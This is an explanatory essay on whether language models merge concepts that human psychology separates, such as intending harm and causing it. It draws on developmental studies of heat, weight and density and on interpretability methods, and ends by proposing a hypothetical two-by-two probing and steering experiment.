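# Do language models merge concepts that human psychology keeps separate, and what would that mean for explaining their behaviour?

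## What does it mean for a model to merge two concepts?

A language model merges two concepts when it uses one internal representation where a theory of the subject distinguishes two. The idea comes from developmental psychology and the history of science, where researchers ask whether a child or an early physicist had a single concept where a modern adult has two. It matters for interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a trained model's behaviour by examining its internals. These explanations usually borrow words from human psychology, such as saying that a model refused because it detected an intention to harm, or advised leniency because it took the damage for an accident. Those words imply distinctions that may have no counterpart in the model.

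Suppose one roofer loosens a rung on a colleague's ladder, hoping he will fall, but the colleague spots the rung and climbs down unhurt. Another roofer checks her ladder properly but misses a hairline crack, and her colleague breaks a wrist. Only the first roofer intended harm, though only the second caused any, and most people would treat them very differently. Suppose also that a model has a single internal quantity that rises in both cases, and that its advice about whom to dismiss depends on it. An engineer studies the model on ordinary assaults and poisonings, where the attacker both intends harm and causes it, sees the quantity rise every time, and names it "intent to harm".

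The name fits every case the engineer looked at, but it gives a false explanation of the careful roofer's case. It implies that the model advised dismissal because it judged that she meant to cause the injury, when nothing in this model represents what she meant separately from what happened to the wrist. The name would also mislead anyone trying to fix the model, because an instruction to give intentions more weight would have nothing separate to act on.

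### Looking inside a model

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), which pass through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state, that later layers use in their computations. The model predicts the next token from the final hidden state of the last token. Within each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and units called neurons transform the information at each position.

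A direction is a vector in the space of hidden states along which researchers suppose some property varies. If $h$ is a hidden state and $v$ is a direction of length one, the dot product $v \cdot h$ measures how far $h$ lies along $v$. A feature is a direction, usually found by a tool, that responds to some property of the text, such as words of praise or mentions of the colour red.

The best-known tool of this sort is the sparse autoencoder. It rewrites a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary,

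$$h \approx \sum_i z_i d_i,$$

where the $d_i$ are the features and nearly all the weights $z_i$ are zero. In the standard version, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, set out in detail, training minimises the squared error of this sum plus a penalty on the size of the weights. The dictionary comes without names. A person or another language model reads the passages on which a feature is strongest and writes a label for it.

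To build a probe, a researcher chooses a property and trains a simple classifier to read it from a model's hidden states. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) used probes for four motives that a model might attribute to a whistleblower, including intent to harm. For that motive, the probe's reading did not differ from the model's own rating. Wu and Shi inferred that the model's low ratings of malice come from a weak internal signal, not from understating malice when it answers. But if the probe tracked unpleasantness in general, the result would not be specific to malice. A successful probe also does not show that later layers use the information it finds.

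Researchers change a model's internal activity to test whether it affects the output. In steering, they add a direction to the hidden state and see how the output changes. In patching, they copy one component's activity from one prompt into another and measure the effect on the answer. The two prompts often form a minimal pair, which means they differ only in the property being tested, as in "She comforted the crying child" and "She mocked the crying child." A contrast set consists of two groups of texts whose difference is used to define a direction or train a probe. The engineer in the roofer case made the mistake of using a contrast set in which the intention and the injury always changed together.

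### Heat and temperature, weight and density

Psychologists call a concept undifferentiated when it unites parts that a later theory assigns to separate concepts. The standard historical example is heat. *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults* (Carey, 1988) describes a 1983 study by Carey and Marianne Wiser of the Academy of Florence. This seventeenth-century group, who called themselves the Experimenters, were the first to study thermal phenomena systematically.

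Modern physics treats heat and temperature as different types of quantity. When a cup of water at 80 degrees Fahrenheit is mixed with a cup at 100, their amounts of heat add up, but the temperature of the mixture is 90. The Florentines had one notion with parts of both, a causal strength (like heat) and a felt intensity (like temperature). They related a single "degree of heat" to mechanical effects, and a modern reader can tell from context that the phrase sometimes meant temperature and sometimes an amount of heat. They did not quantify the two separately or look for a law connecting them. Joseph Black did both in the eighteenth century. He explained the melting of snow by an amount of heat, and freezing and boiling by a temperature.

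Smith, Carey and Wiser (1985) argue in *On differentiation* that the Florentines had a single concept, although it combined the idea of a heat that makes water boil with the idea of felt hotness. These two ideas, which are not the modern pair, would count as separate concepts only if they played separate roles in the surrounding theory, and nobody in Florence used one to explain one phenomenon and the other to explain another. Following the historian Thomas Kuhn, Smith and colleagues add that the parts of such a concept are distinct enough, and that it causes trouble only when applied to cases where those parts do not go together. The psychologist Jean Piaget had thought such concepts were blurred or half-formed.

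Smith and colleagues derive from this criteria for an undifferentiated concept. There should be no distinguishable context in which the person applies the components separately and systematically. In some contexts, the person should apply both to the same phenomenon unsystematically, so that the judgments look confused to anyone who has the later concepts. The person should never relate either component on its own to another concept, or have any explicit belief about how the two components are related.

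Smith and colleagues tried the criteria on 78 children aged three to nine. Piaget and his colleague Bärbel Inhelder had reported that young children merge size and weight; some of the children they tested said that popcorn gets heavier when it pops, because it gets bigger. Smith and colleagues suspected that the old tasks were too hard, and built easier ones. Each child handled eight cubes and said which would fit into a box and which would collapse a foam-rubber bridge. Two of the cubes were small but heavy, made of steel or brass, and two were large but light, made of Styrofoam or balsa. A child with a single concept of size and weight should have made more errors on those four. The children made only 11 errors in 624 answers about the box. They made more about the bridge, but their error rate was lower for those four cubes (10%) than for the others (14%). So even the three-year-olds had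 separate concepts of size and weight in these tasks.

Most of the five- to seven-year-olds did not reliably distinguish weight from density, which in these tasks meant only "heavy for its size". After long practice with the two metals, the children sorted covered blocks into a steel family and an aluminium family. The smallest steel blocks weighed less than the largest aluminium ones, and 85% of the errors were on blocks where weight and density indicated different families. Most of the three- and four-year-olds sorted by weight alone. The five- to seven-year-olds most commonly allowed for size with one block and ignored it with the next. Across three density tasks, 15 of the 18 five-year-olds and 9 of the 12 six- and seven-year-olds fitted the pattern expected if the two concepts were undifferentiated, while two-thirds of the eight- and nine-year-olds distinguished them.

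Children also made the opposite error. When asked only which of two cylinders was heavier, eleven children let density influence their answers. The density tasks had already identified eight of them as having one concept for both weight and density, and seven of those eight had done a density task earlier in the same session. They used whichever part of the concept the situation had made prominent.

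Inconsistent answers are ambiguous evidence, since a child who has the concept of density but finds the comparison difficult will also be inconsistent. Smith and colleagues partly address this with one of their density tasks, in which the children could see what each object was made of and had just learned in practice which materials were heavier. This should have helped any child who had the concept but struggled with the comparison. The children under eight did no better on this task and mostly judged by weight instead. The groups were small and all came from private and nursery schools around Boston, so the ages are less certain than the pattern.

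Weight and density can end up in one concept because "heavy" is always a comparison. A telephone can be heavy for a telephone, and a bag can be heavy for a child but light for an adult. "Heavy for its size" is another such comparison, and a child who thinks of steel as a kind of object, and not yet as the material an object is made of throughout, has little reason to separate it from the others.

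### Five arrangements that give the same answers

A language model merges two concepts when it uses one internal concept where a theory of the domain has two, and there is no context in which it applies the two separately. A probe may recover a trace of a distinction that no later layer uses, but that trace does not count as a second concept because the model never applies it. A single context in which the model reliably treats the two differently refutes a claim of merging, while repeated failures to find one only make the claim more likely.

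At least five internal arrangements would produce the same answers in ordinary cases, where the person who means harm also does it. But they have different implications for the roofers.

| Arrangement | What the model has | What follows for the two roofers |
|---|---|---|
| One concept is absent | Harm done, and nothing for intention | No blame for the saboteur whose plan failed |
| Two concepts that go together | Both, with each serving as evidence for the other | The careful roofer looks malicious until the text rules it out |
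| Merged concept | One concept with both components | Blame for either, in proportions that shift with the wording |
| Shared mechanism | Both, with common components that produce blame | Blame for either, but a correct answer to the question who meant it |
| Broader category | Both, under a wider concept such as "safety incident" | Both count as incidents, and the model can still sort them |

The children provide examples of the first two. Half of the three- and four-year-olds showed no sign of the idea "heavy for its size" in any density task, even after training designed to bring it out. Children with an undifferentiated concept would have shown some sign of that idea in at least one task, so Smith and colleagues conclude that density was missing from these children's concepts.

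The belief that two properties go together is easier to mistake for a merged concept. When asked to pick a piece of aluminium that weighed as much as a given piece of steel, or a ball of wax that weighed as much as one of clay, children under eight often chose the one of the same size. These same children had kept size and weight apart with the box and the bridge. They used size as a rough guide to weight when they were not allowed to lift the objects, and most preferred to lift when they could. Piaget and Inhelder at times described these choices as evidence of a fused notion of size and weight. Carey points out that the Florentine texts could in principle have had a similar origin. Scientists who had separate concepts of heat and temperature, and who believed that a given amount of heat always warms a given mass by the same number of degrees, might have used one quantity as a stand-in for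 the other. The only evidence against this is the role of "degree of heat" throughout the Academy's work.

Language models can process two concepts with the same mechanism and still represent the difference between them. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) studied 14 models and located the attention heads that move a model's verdict on moral questions. The same heads carry about the same share of the effect when the question concerns etiquette, prudence, taste or evidence. This overlap doesn't show that the models merge the immoral with the rude, because they could also tell the standards apart. When a prompt asked which standard was at stake, the models' most probable answer matched the human annotators' choice 81 to 92% of the time.

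Carey's example of a broader category is the dog. Adults have separate concepts of collie and poodle under a general concept of dog. A two-year-old may have only the general concept, and so not distinguish collies from poodles. But the child has not merged two concepts, because the concept of dog can play the same role in the adult's thinking as in the child's. By contrast, physics after Black has no concept that covers just heat and temperature, and no use for the Florentine concept. One way to examine a suspected merger is therefore to ask whether the wide concept survives in the theory that draws the distinction. A concept of wrongdoing survives alongside the concepts of murder and theft, but it is harder to say what would survive of a concept whose content is "meant it or did it".

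Merging also differs from polysemanticity, in which a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic when two distinct concepts both activate it strongly and intervening on it affects behaviour connected with both. One neuron might respond to both legal citations and knitting patterns. The model can still distinguish law from knitting, because other neurons respond to only one of them and the hidden state as a whole differs.

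A common explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features in its hidden states than those states have dimensions. For example, three arrows drawn on a sheet of paper at 120 degrees to one another can each be described by a horizontal and a vertical coordinate. Each coordinate helps describe more than one arrow, but the three arrows remain distinct. Polysemanticity is therefore a property of the unit a researcher has chosen to examine, whereas merging is a claim about the whole model. Merging also concerns two concepts that a theory relates closely, which is part of what makes it hard to notice.

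### In the model, in the tool or in the label

An apparent merger can come from the instrument. Let $I$ be 1 if a person meant harm and 0 otherwise, and let $O$ be 1 if harm occurred. Suppose a model keeps the two on separate, perpendicular directions of length one:

$$h = I\,v_1 + O\,v_2.$$

The engineer's contrast set contains only cases where $I$ and $O$ are both 1 and cases where both are 0. The difference between the two groups is $v_1 + v_2$, and the saboteur ($I=1$, $O=0$) and the careful roofer ($I=0$, $O=1$) get the same score along that direction, so the engineer's direction merges two variables that the model represents separately. If the model instead computes $h = (I+O)\,u$, with a single direction $u$, the two roofers produce the same hidden state, and no probe can tell them apart there. With this contrast set, the engineer would see the same result in both situations.

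Sparse autoencoders can make a related error without a contrast set. *Feature Hedging* (2025) examines a sparse autoencoder with room for only one feature, trained on data with two properties, the second of which occurs only with the first. The training error is lowest when the feature points somewhere between the first property alone and the sum of the two. When the two properties tend to exclude each other, the feature includes a negative amount of the second, and a stronger sparsity penalty does not help. This may happen because squared error is lower when an autoencoder with too few features reconstructs several properties badly than when it reconstructs one well.

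A larger dictionary may separate the mixed meanings. Barez and colleagues describe how a feature that responds to "bank" in every sense can split, in a larger autoencoder, into one for investment banks and one for river banks. We therefore shouldn't assume that the smaller autoencoder's feature is a concept of the model. But more specific features don't always represent the model more accurately. Barez and colleagues also describe a general feature for words that start with S that fails to respond to "short", because a feature specific to that word has absorbed part of the general feature's direction. This can make it look as if the model doesn't represent "short" as a word that starts with S, when it may.

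The name researchers give a concept can also mislead readers about what a model merges. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, searched four models for the components that determine whether a sentence such as "The victim was examined by the" continues with an animate or an inanimate noun. Their animate nouns were all words for persons, such as "officer" and "farmer", because they wanted to contrast intentional agents with inanimate causes rather than study life in general. The result therefore supports a claim about people and things. A reader who sees only the word "animacy" may assume that it also covers dogs and beetles, and conclude that the model has one concept for everything alive, which the experiment did not test.

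Labels also depend on the vocabulary available to whoever writes them. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), a neuron in an image model receives the label "cdplayer" under one set of annotations and "videoplayer" under another, though it probably responds to media players of any sort. When a language model writes the labels, it may also give a name that sounds like a concept to a statistical pattern that matches no concept people would recognise. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which builds a library of more than 33,000 concepts named by a language model, treats this as a failure that its validation has to rule out.

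Even with a sound tool and a careful label, saying that a model has merged two concepts assumes a theory on which they should be separate. New theories sometimes split one concept into two and sometimes combine two into one. For example, Aristotle distinguished natural motion from violent motion, and Galileo combined them because the distinction made no difference. An Aristotelian who examined Galileo's mind would have concluded that he had merged two concepts.

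Moral psychology has an ongoing dispute of the same form. Elliot Turiel argued in the 1980s that people treat moral wrongs as separate from breaches of convention, because they regard moral wrongs as more serious, more general and independent of what any authority says. Jonathan Haidt, and Chandra Sripada with Stephen Stich, think moral judgment is one use of a broader capacity for evaluating conduct. A model with a single concept of bad conduct has merged two concepts if Turiel is right, but may resemble people fairly closely if the others are. Liga and colleagues don't take a side and use the distinction only to build their comparisons. That is reasonable for an experiment, but anyone who wants to say that a model departs from human psychology will have to choose between these accounts.

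The human list of concepts may also be too short. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information and do not require that people have a word for it. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) study what happens when a model relies on a concept that the human list lacks. The known concepts then relate to one another in ways that no arrangement of the existing list can make consistent. They detected such contradictions in language and image models, and found that adding the missing concept to an interpretable model brought its representations closer to human reasoning. If two human concepts seem confused inside a model, the model may therefore be relying on a third concept that nobody has named.

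## Why would training on text merge concepts that people separate?

Most of a language model's training adjusts its weights so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that comes next in a text. Nobody specifies which concepts the model should keep apart, so any distinction between intending harm and causing it has to arise as a by-product. Whether it does depends on how much the distinction improves prediction, how much capacity the model has, and how long training lasts.

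### Distinctions that change what comes next

A perfect predictor can ignore any difference between two passages that never affects what follows them. The theory of computational mechanics makes this precise. Two pasts are predictively equivalent, and belong to the same causal state, if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. Optimal prediction requires distinguishing only between causal states. If every story about the careful roofer continued exactly as the same story about the saboteur would, training would give a model no reason to represent the difference between them.

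The condition applies to all future tokens, not only the next one. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate this with a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and then a random 0 or 1. Suppose a reader starts at an unknown point and sees two digits. If they are "01", the random digit comes next. If they are "10", either digit could be the random one. In both cases the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But after "01" the digit after that is certain to be 0, while after "10" it is 0 only a quarter of the time. Merging the two pasts would not affect predictions of the next digit, but would make predictions of the one after it worse.

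What the reader should track is a belief state, the probability of each hidden state of the process given the tokens so far. Let $\eta$ be the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, and let $T^{(x)}$ be the matrix of probabilities that the process emits token $x$ while moving from one hidden state to another. Bayes' rule then gives the new belief state,

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

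where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so that the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on processes of this kind and used linear regression to look for belief states in the hidden states. One process produces two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they match. An ideal predictor of it needs 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit. The distances between the transformer's representations closely matched the distances between belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect fit), but matched the distances between next-token predictions much less closely (0.31). So the network represented pasts differently even when they gave the same next-token probabilities. The researchers found the full set of belief states only by combining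 all the layers, so someone who examines a single layer can miss a distinction that the model represents.

These processes had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, so they were much simpler than English. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six open language models with up to nine billion parameters. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 tokens from 40 artificial processes and recovered the belief states with peak $R^2$ values between 0.83 and 0.99. Moving the models' activations towards a different belief state also moved their predictions towards those implied by that state. But the researchers had selected processes with low randomness and distinctive belief states. They also could not establish whether the information that goes beyond the next token affects later predictions, which is the question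 that matters most here.

Real models predict imperfectly and may give too much weight to the immediate future. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of network to predict moves in the board game Othello. Two different Othello boards can allow the same legal moves, although play will usually diverge later. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks on many small datasets that randomly labelled each board 0 or 1, and tested how the networks extended these labels to new games. On a scale where 1 is ideal, a transformer without Othello training scored 0.84 for treating different boards differently, while a transformer that had learned to predict moves scored 0.62. The two were about equally consistent (0.71 and 0.70) when different games led to the same board.

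The trained networks also gave more similar answers for two different boards when the boards had the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that had exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

By contrast, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) report in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that seven language models trained on Othello did learn the layout of the board, with accuracies of up to 99%. Both results can hold, because a model's hidden states can contain information about the board even if the model generalises according to legal moves when given a new task. The model hasn't merged boards with the same legal next moves into one concept, since it must treat them differently to predict legal moves well later in the game. But its behaviour on the new task does suggest that a model is less able to put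 a distinction to new uses when that distinction has only distant consequences.

Some developers train models to predict several tokens at once, but this doesn't necessarily prevent this merging of concepts. According to *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), it makes the hidden states for two passages more similar when they lead to the same later token, even if their next tokens differ. Ordinary next-token training makes the hidden states for such passages less similar.

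Most distinctions in human psychology show up often in text. An account of the careful roofer may go on to describe an apology and an insurance claim, while an account of the saboteur may go on to describe an arrest. Words such as "deliberately" and "accidentally", which are common in novels and court reports, also change what a reader should expect. Predictive equivalence is therefore a poor explanation for a merger of intention and outcome, but a better one for distinctions that people perceive but seldom write about. A model may still merge concepts that predict different text if the difference rarely matters, because training rewards the average improvement over all text. If a distinction matters at one token in a million, even a large gain at that token barely changes the average, and the model may reduce its errors more by using its capacity for something else.

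### Two properties in one dimension

The simplest case of limited capacity has two properties and room for one number. Let $a$ stand for intending harm and $b$ for causing it, each scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, and let $\rho$ be their correlation. Their sum and difference, scaled to keep the total variance the same, are

$$s = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad d = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}},$$

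and these have variances

$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = 1+\rho, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(d) = 1-\rho.$$

The total variance is 2, and a model that stores only the sum of intention and harm keeps a fraction $(1+\rho)/2$ of it. With a correlation of 0.9, that is 1.9 out of 2, or 95%. Storing intention alone and estimating harm from it would keep 90.5%, because intention accounts for only 81% of the variance in harm. A network that can store only one number therefore minimises squared error by storing the sum and discarding the difference.

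The missing 5% comes entirely from the few cases where the two properties disagree. Suppose each property is either +1 or −1, equally often. A correlation of 0.9 then means that they agree in 95% of cases, and in those cases their sum determines both exactly. In the other 5% the sum is zero, so the model cannot distinguish the saboteur from the careful roofer.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports this collapse in small trained networks. Each network compresses a list of features $x$ into fewer dimensions and reconstructs them as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$, where $W$ holds the learned directions, $b$ is now a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The networks gave correlated features perpendicular directions if there was room and placed them side by side if there wasn't. They collapsed a pair into its sum only when there was even less room.

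How often the features occur also matters. In one experiment, the networks had to fit three pairs of features into two dimensions. The two features in a pair always occurred together, but their values were independent. When a pair was present in about 5% of the examples or fewer, all six features stayed distinct. When it was present in roughly 25 to 50%, all three pairs collapsed. This is evidence against widespread collapse in language models, because most topics are absent from most text. Hidden states are also large, with 4,096 dimensions in the biggest model that Balcells and colleagues used. But they have to hold many other features, and we can't infer from a toy network how much room a language model has left for a particular pair.

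Natural text has more complicated correlations than these artificial pairs. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained similar networks to record which of 10,000 common words appeared in a chunk of Wikipedia. With 200 dimensions, the directions for words clustered by meaning. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when training penalised large weights, a common practice with language models. Words with overlapping directions could often still be recovered. For example, a linear decoder recovered the twelve months with an $R^2$ of 0.98, although no month's direction was perpendicular to all the others.

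Overlapping directions can still cause errors in unusual cases. In these networks, the word "December" raised the estimate that "Christmas" was present. The word "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members had $R^2$ values above 0.5 in normal text but close to zero when each word appeared alone, so the networks were recovering them largely from the words that usually appear with them. A model that represented intention this way would not have merged it with harm, but an injury would raise its estimate that malice was present.

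Some evidence also suggests that transformers tend to separate properties. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which each token combined the outputs of five hidden processes. Representing every combination of the processes' states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes ten. When the processes were independent, the transformers ended up using about ten dimensions, and wider networks with room for all 242 gave similar results. The transformers also kept the processes apart when one's behaviour depended on another's output, so correlation alone did not make them merge the processes.

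When the processes interacted in ways that separate tracking could not capture, the networks still tracked them separately at first, which reduced their accuracy, and added dimensions later. A network with too few dimensions can therefore drop the relation between two properties before it drops either property. Whether intention and harm are more like these processes or more like the collapsing pairs depends on how much each one affects the text on its own.

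### Broad distinctions before fine ones

A model with enough capacity to represent a distinction may still not have learned it yet. The standard theory of why comes from deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, and whose learning mathematicians can describe exactly. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) used them to explain why children and neural networks tend to learn broad categories before narrow ones, a pattern called progressive differentiation.

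The theory breaks the training data into modes. Each mode pairs a way of grouping items with the properties that go with that grouping. The division between animals and plants is a strong mode, since it predicts many properties of many items, and the division between robins and canaries is a weak one. If $\sigma_k$ is the strength of mode $k$ (its singular value), the time the network takes to learn it is

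$$T_k \propto \frac{1}{\sigma_k}.$$

A mode stays near zero for most of that time and then rises abruptly. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the relation to a simplified model of next-token prediction, assuming that the initial weights and the learning rate are small.

In a linear network that learns to reproduce the two properties with a correlation of 0.9, their sum has a strength of 1.9 and their difference a strength of 0.1, so the difference takes 19 times as long to learn. After the network learns the sum but before it learns the difference, it has in effect one concept of "meant it or did it", even though it has a free dimension in which it could represent the difference. If training stops then, the concept stays merged. More training would separate it, whereas a network with only one dimension could not separate the two properties however long it trained.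 Some of the networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* similarly first learned a solution that kept only the main directions of variation, then moved to a better one that separated more features.

Evidence is mixed on whether networks trained on natural language learn broad distinctions before fine ones. A two-layer transformer in *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* separated animals from plants before it learned finer distinctions. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) used saved checkpoints of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, to test when probes could first identify 35 categories of words in the weights that turn the final hidden state into predictions. All 35 became readable between training steps 128 and 1,000, and 19 of them at step 256. In the larger Pythia-1B, the range was 128 to 2,000, with a median of 512. If broad distinctions generally came long before fine ones,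 we might expect the categories to become readable over a wider range of steps, at least if some of them are much narrower than others.

*How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) describes something like the reverse order. It used sparse autoencoders to follow the features of an English and Japanese model through training. Features tied to particular tokens became more common first, followed by features for synonyms or related words. By the end, more features also responded to corresponding words in both languages. The analysis of word meanings sampled 100 features per checkpoint, and the autoencoders themselves may account for part of the pattern. But the result is a reminder that learning also joins things that ought to be joined, such as an English word and its Japanese translation, which a model would otherwise represent as separate concepts.

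Fully trained models seem to handle fine distinctions less well than broad ones. *XCOMPS* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tested an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of sentences in 17 languages. The model did well when it had to prefer "A toaster is used for heating food" to the same sentence about a wren, but worse when the alternative was a coffee maker, a refrigerator or a kettle. We would expect this drop if models learn weak modes late or badly, but we would also expect it of any learner facing harder questions. Some of the questions are also debatable, since a kettle does heat something that people consume. A model that makes such errors may well distinguish kettles from toasters in other contexts.

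### Do models compress their concepts more than people do?

A more general proposal is that language models favour compact concepts over preserving the differences between the items in each concept. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, using three psychological datasets from the 1970s that together contain 1,049 items in 34 categories. People had rated how typical each item was of its category. For example, they rated a robin as a more typical bird than a bat.

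Shani and colleagues took the vectors that more than 40 models assign to these words and sorted them into clusters with a standard algorithm, k-means. They scored a clustering by

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c}\sum_{i \in c}\lVert e_i - \bar e_c\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the number of bits that an item's cluster $C$ gives about the item's identity $X$. With 34 clusters of equal size, the cluster would give about 5.1 of the 10 bits needed to identify an item. The second term measures how far the item vectors $e_i$ lie from the centre of their cluster, $\bar e_c$. More clusters usually make the first term larger and the second smaller. The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between them and was 1 in the experiments. A lower score means a more efficient compromise.

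The clusters matched the human categories fairly well. Agreement reached about 0.55 in the best layers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. In OLMo-7B, an open model with many saved checkpoints, most of the agreement developed early, rising from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps. The models matched human typicality ratings only weakly. Shani and colleagues measured the similarity between each item's vector and the vector for its category name, such as "robin" and "bird", and for most models the correlation between these similarities and the human ratings was below 0.2. The models' clusters also had lower values of $\mathcal{L}$ than the human categories at every number of clusters tested, which Shani and colleagues interpret as aggressive compression by the models and a richer, less efficient organisation in people.

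The efficiency comparison is less informative than it looks because it favours k-means clusters over categories that people developed for other purposes. The k-means algorithm searches for clusters with little spread around their centres, and the second term of $\mathcal{L}$ measures that same spread. The typicality result doesn't have this problem, but it isn't evidence of merging either, because a model that doesn't represent robins as more typical birds than penguins could still distinguish the two.

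Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They showed models examples of descriptions paired with words, then gave a new description and asked for the word. With 24 examples, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 produced exactly the intended word 89% of the time. They then used the models' hidden states from this task to predict human ratings of features, such as how fast animals are. For 48 of the 52 combinations of category and feature, the correlation with the human ratings was above 0.5, and the median was 0.82.

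The hidden states did less well at predicting which of three pictured objects people would pick as the odd one out. They predicted 52% of the choices, against a ceiling of about 68% set by the agreement between people. Predictions were worst when the choice depended on colour or texture. Text contains relatively little information about how things look, so this weakness is consistent with the idea that models learn the distinctions that help them predict text.

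Both studies can be right because they measured different things. A word such as "bat" is ambiguous unless a full description shows which concept is meant. The similarity between the vectors for "robin" and "bird" is also a single number that combines everything the two vectors encode. People may judge typicality from several properties at once, such as size, song and flight. A hidden state can contain accurate information about an animal's speed and still have little overall similarity to the vector for "animal". Model size probably isn't the whole explanation, because Shani and colleagues included models with up to 72 billion parameters.

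The study of descriptions is more relevant to merging because it shows models keeping many concepts apart in at least one context. But Xu and colleagues caution that models do not necessarily use these representations when they generate ordinary text. A model might distinguish an accident from an attack when a prompt supplies the two definitions, but not use that distinction when someone asks it which roofer to dismiss.

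## How can an experiment tell one concept from two?

To tell whether a model has one concept or two, an experiment needs texts where one property is present and the other is absent. For example, stories in which a character both intends harm and causes it cannot separate a concept of intending harm from a concept of causing it. The usual design therefore includes all four combinations, in which the character intends harm and causes it, only intends it, only causes it, or does neither. The experiment also has to test what the model does with the distinction, because a probe can find one that no later layer uses.

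### The two-by-two test

In a hypothetical experiment on intention and outcome, a researcher writes 200 scenes set on building sites, each in four versions that differ in as few words as possible.

| | The colleague breaks a wrist | The colleague climbs down unhurt |
|---|---|---|
| The roofer loosens the rung on purpose | Attack | Failed attempt |
| The roofer checks the ladder and misses a crack | Accident | Ordinary day |

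The engineer who named the model's quantity "intent to harm" had looked only at attacks, which involve both intent and harm, and ordinary days, which involve neither. Only one of the two is present in a failed attempt (intent) or an accident (harm), so these cases can distinguish them.

People rate the scenes before any model reads them. They should agree on who meant harm and who got hurt, and find the four versions about equally vivid. Otherwise an apparent effect of intention may come from the wording, since "loosened" sounds more suspicious than "checked". Swapping roles helps rule out cues from the characters' names and their places in the story. *Before the Choice* (2026), a study of how models represent future states before they choose an action, uses pairs of small artificial worlds. In one world, the first of two states leads to a reward and the second to a dead end. In the other,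 these outcomes are swapped. The labels and the chosen action stay the same, so a probe that relies on a constant cue will get one of the worlds wrong. In the roofing scenes, the saboteur and the careful roofer would trade names and places in the story.

Next, the researcher trains a probe for intention on attacks and accidents only. Someone gets hurt in all of these scenes, so the probe cannot succeed by detecting harm alone, but it can still succeed by using a merged quantity that adds intention and harm. Suppose attacks score 2 on this quantity, failed attempts and accidents score 1, and ordinary days score 0. A probe with a threshold of 1.5 then separates attacks from accidents perfectly. It also ranks failed attempts above ordinary days, so a measure based only on ranking would give it a perfect score on the harmless scenes too. The researcher can detect the merger only by comparing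 failed attempts with accidents, which both score 1.

If the probe fails that comparison, the researcher should train a new one on failed attempts and accidents and test it on unfamiliar scenes. If the new probe succeeds, the model does represent the difference, even though the first probe missed it. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why a direction may fail in a new context: it may have picked up something that only correlated with the concept in the training data, or the model may encode the concept differently in the two contexts.

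The researcher then adds the intention direction to the model's hidden states as it reads scenes that leave both the motive and the ending open, and asks it "Did she mean it?" and "Was anyone hurt?" Finally, the researcher removes the parts of the model that respond to both failed attempts and accidents, and again measures how much blame the model assigns and how it answers the questions. The table shows what this invented experiment would find, if there were no noise, under each of the five arrangements described earlier. Steering effects are in percentage points, and blame is on a scale from 0 to 100.

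| Arrangement | Probe: attacks against accidents | Same probe: failed attempts against accidents | Steering: "meant it" / "was hurt" | After removing the common parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One concept (intention) is absent | 50% | 50% | 0 / 0 | There are none to remove |
| Two concepts that go together | 100% | 100% | +40 / +15 | There are none to remove |
| Merged concept | 100% | 50% | +40 / +40 | Blame falls by 30, and correct answers on "meant it" fall from 75% to 50% |
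| Shared mechanism | 100% | 100% | +40 / 0 | Blame falls by 30, and correct answers stay at 100% |
| Broader category | 100% | 100% | +40 / 0 | The model stops calling either an incident, and correct answers stay at 100% |

The merged model starts at 75% because it is right about attacks and ordinary days and at chance on the rest. If two concepts are separate but correlated, steering towards intention also makes an injury seem more likely, but this effect should disappear once the scene states that nobody got hurt. The effect would persist if the concepts were merged.

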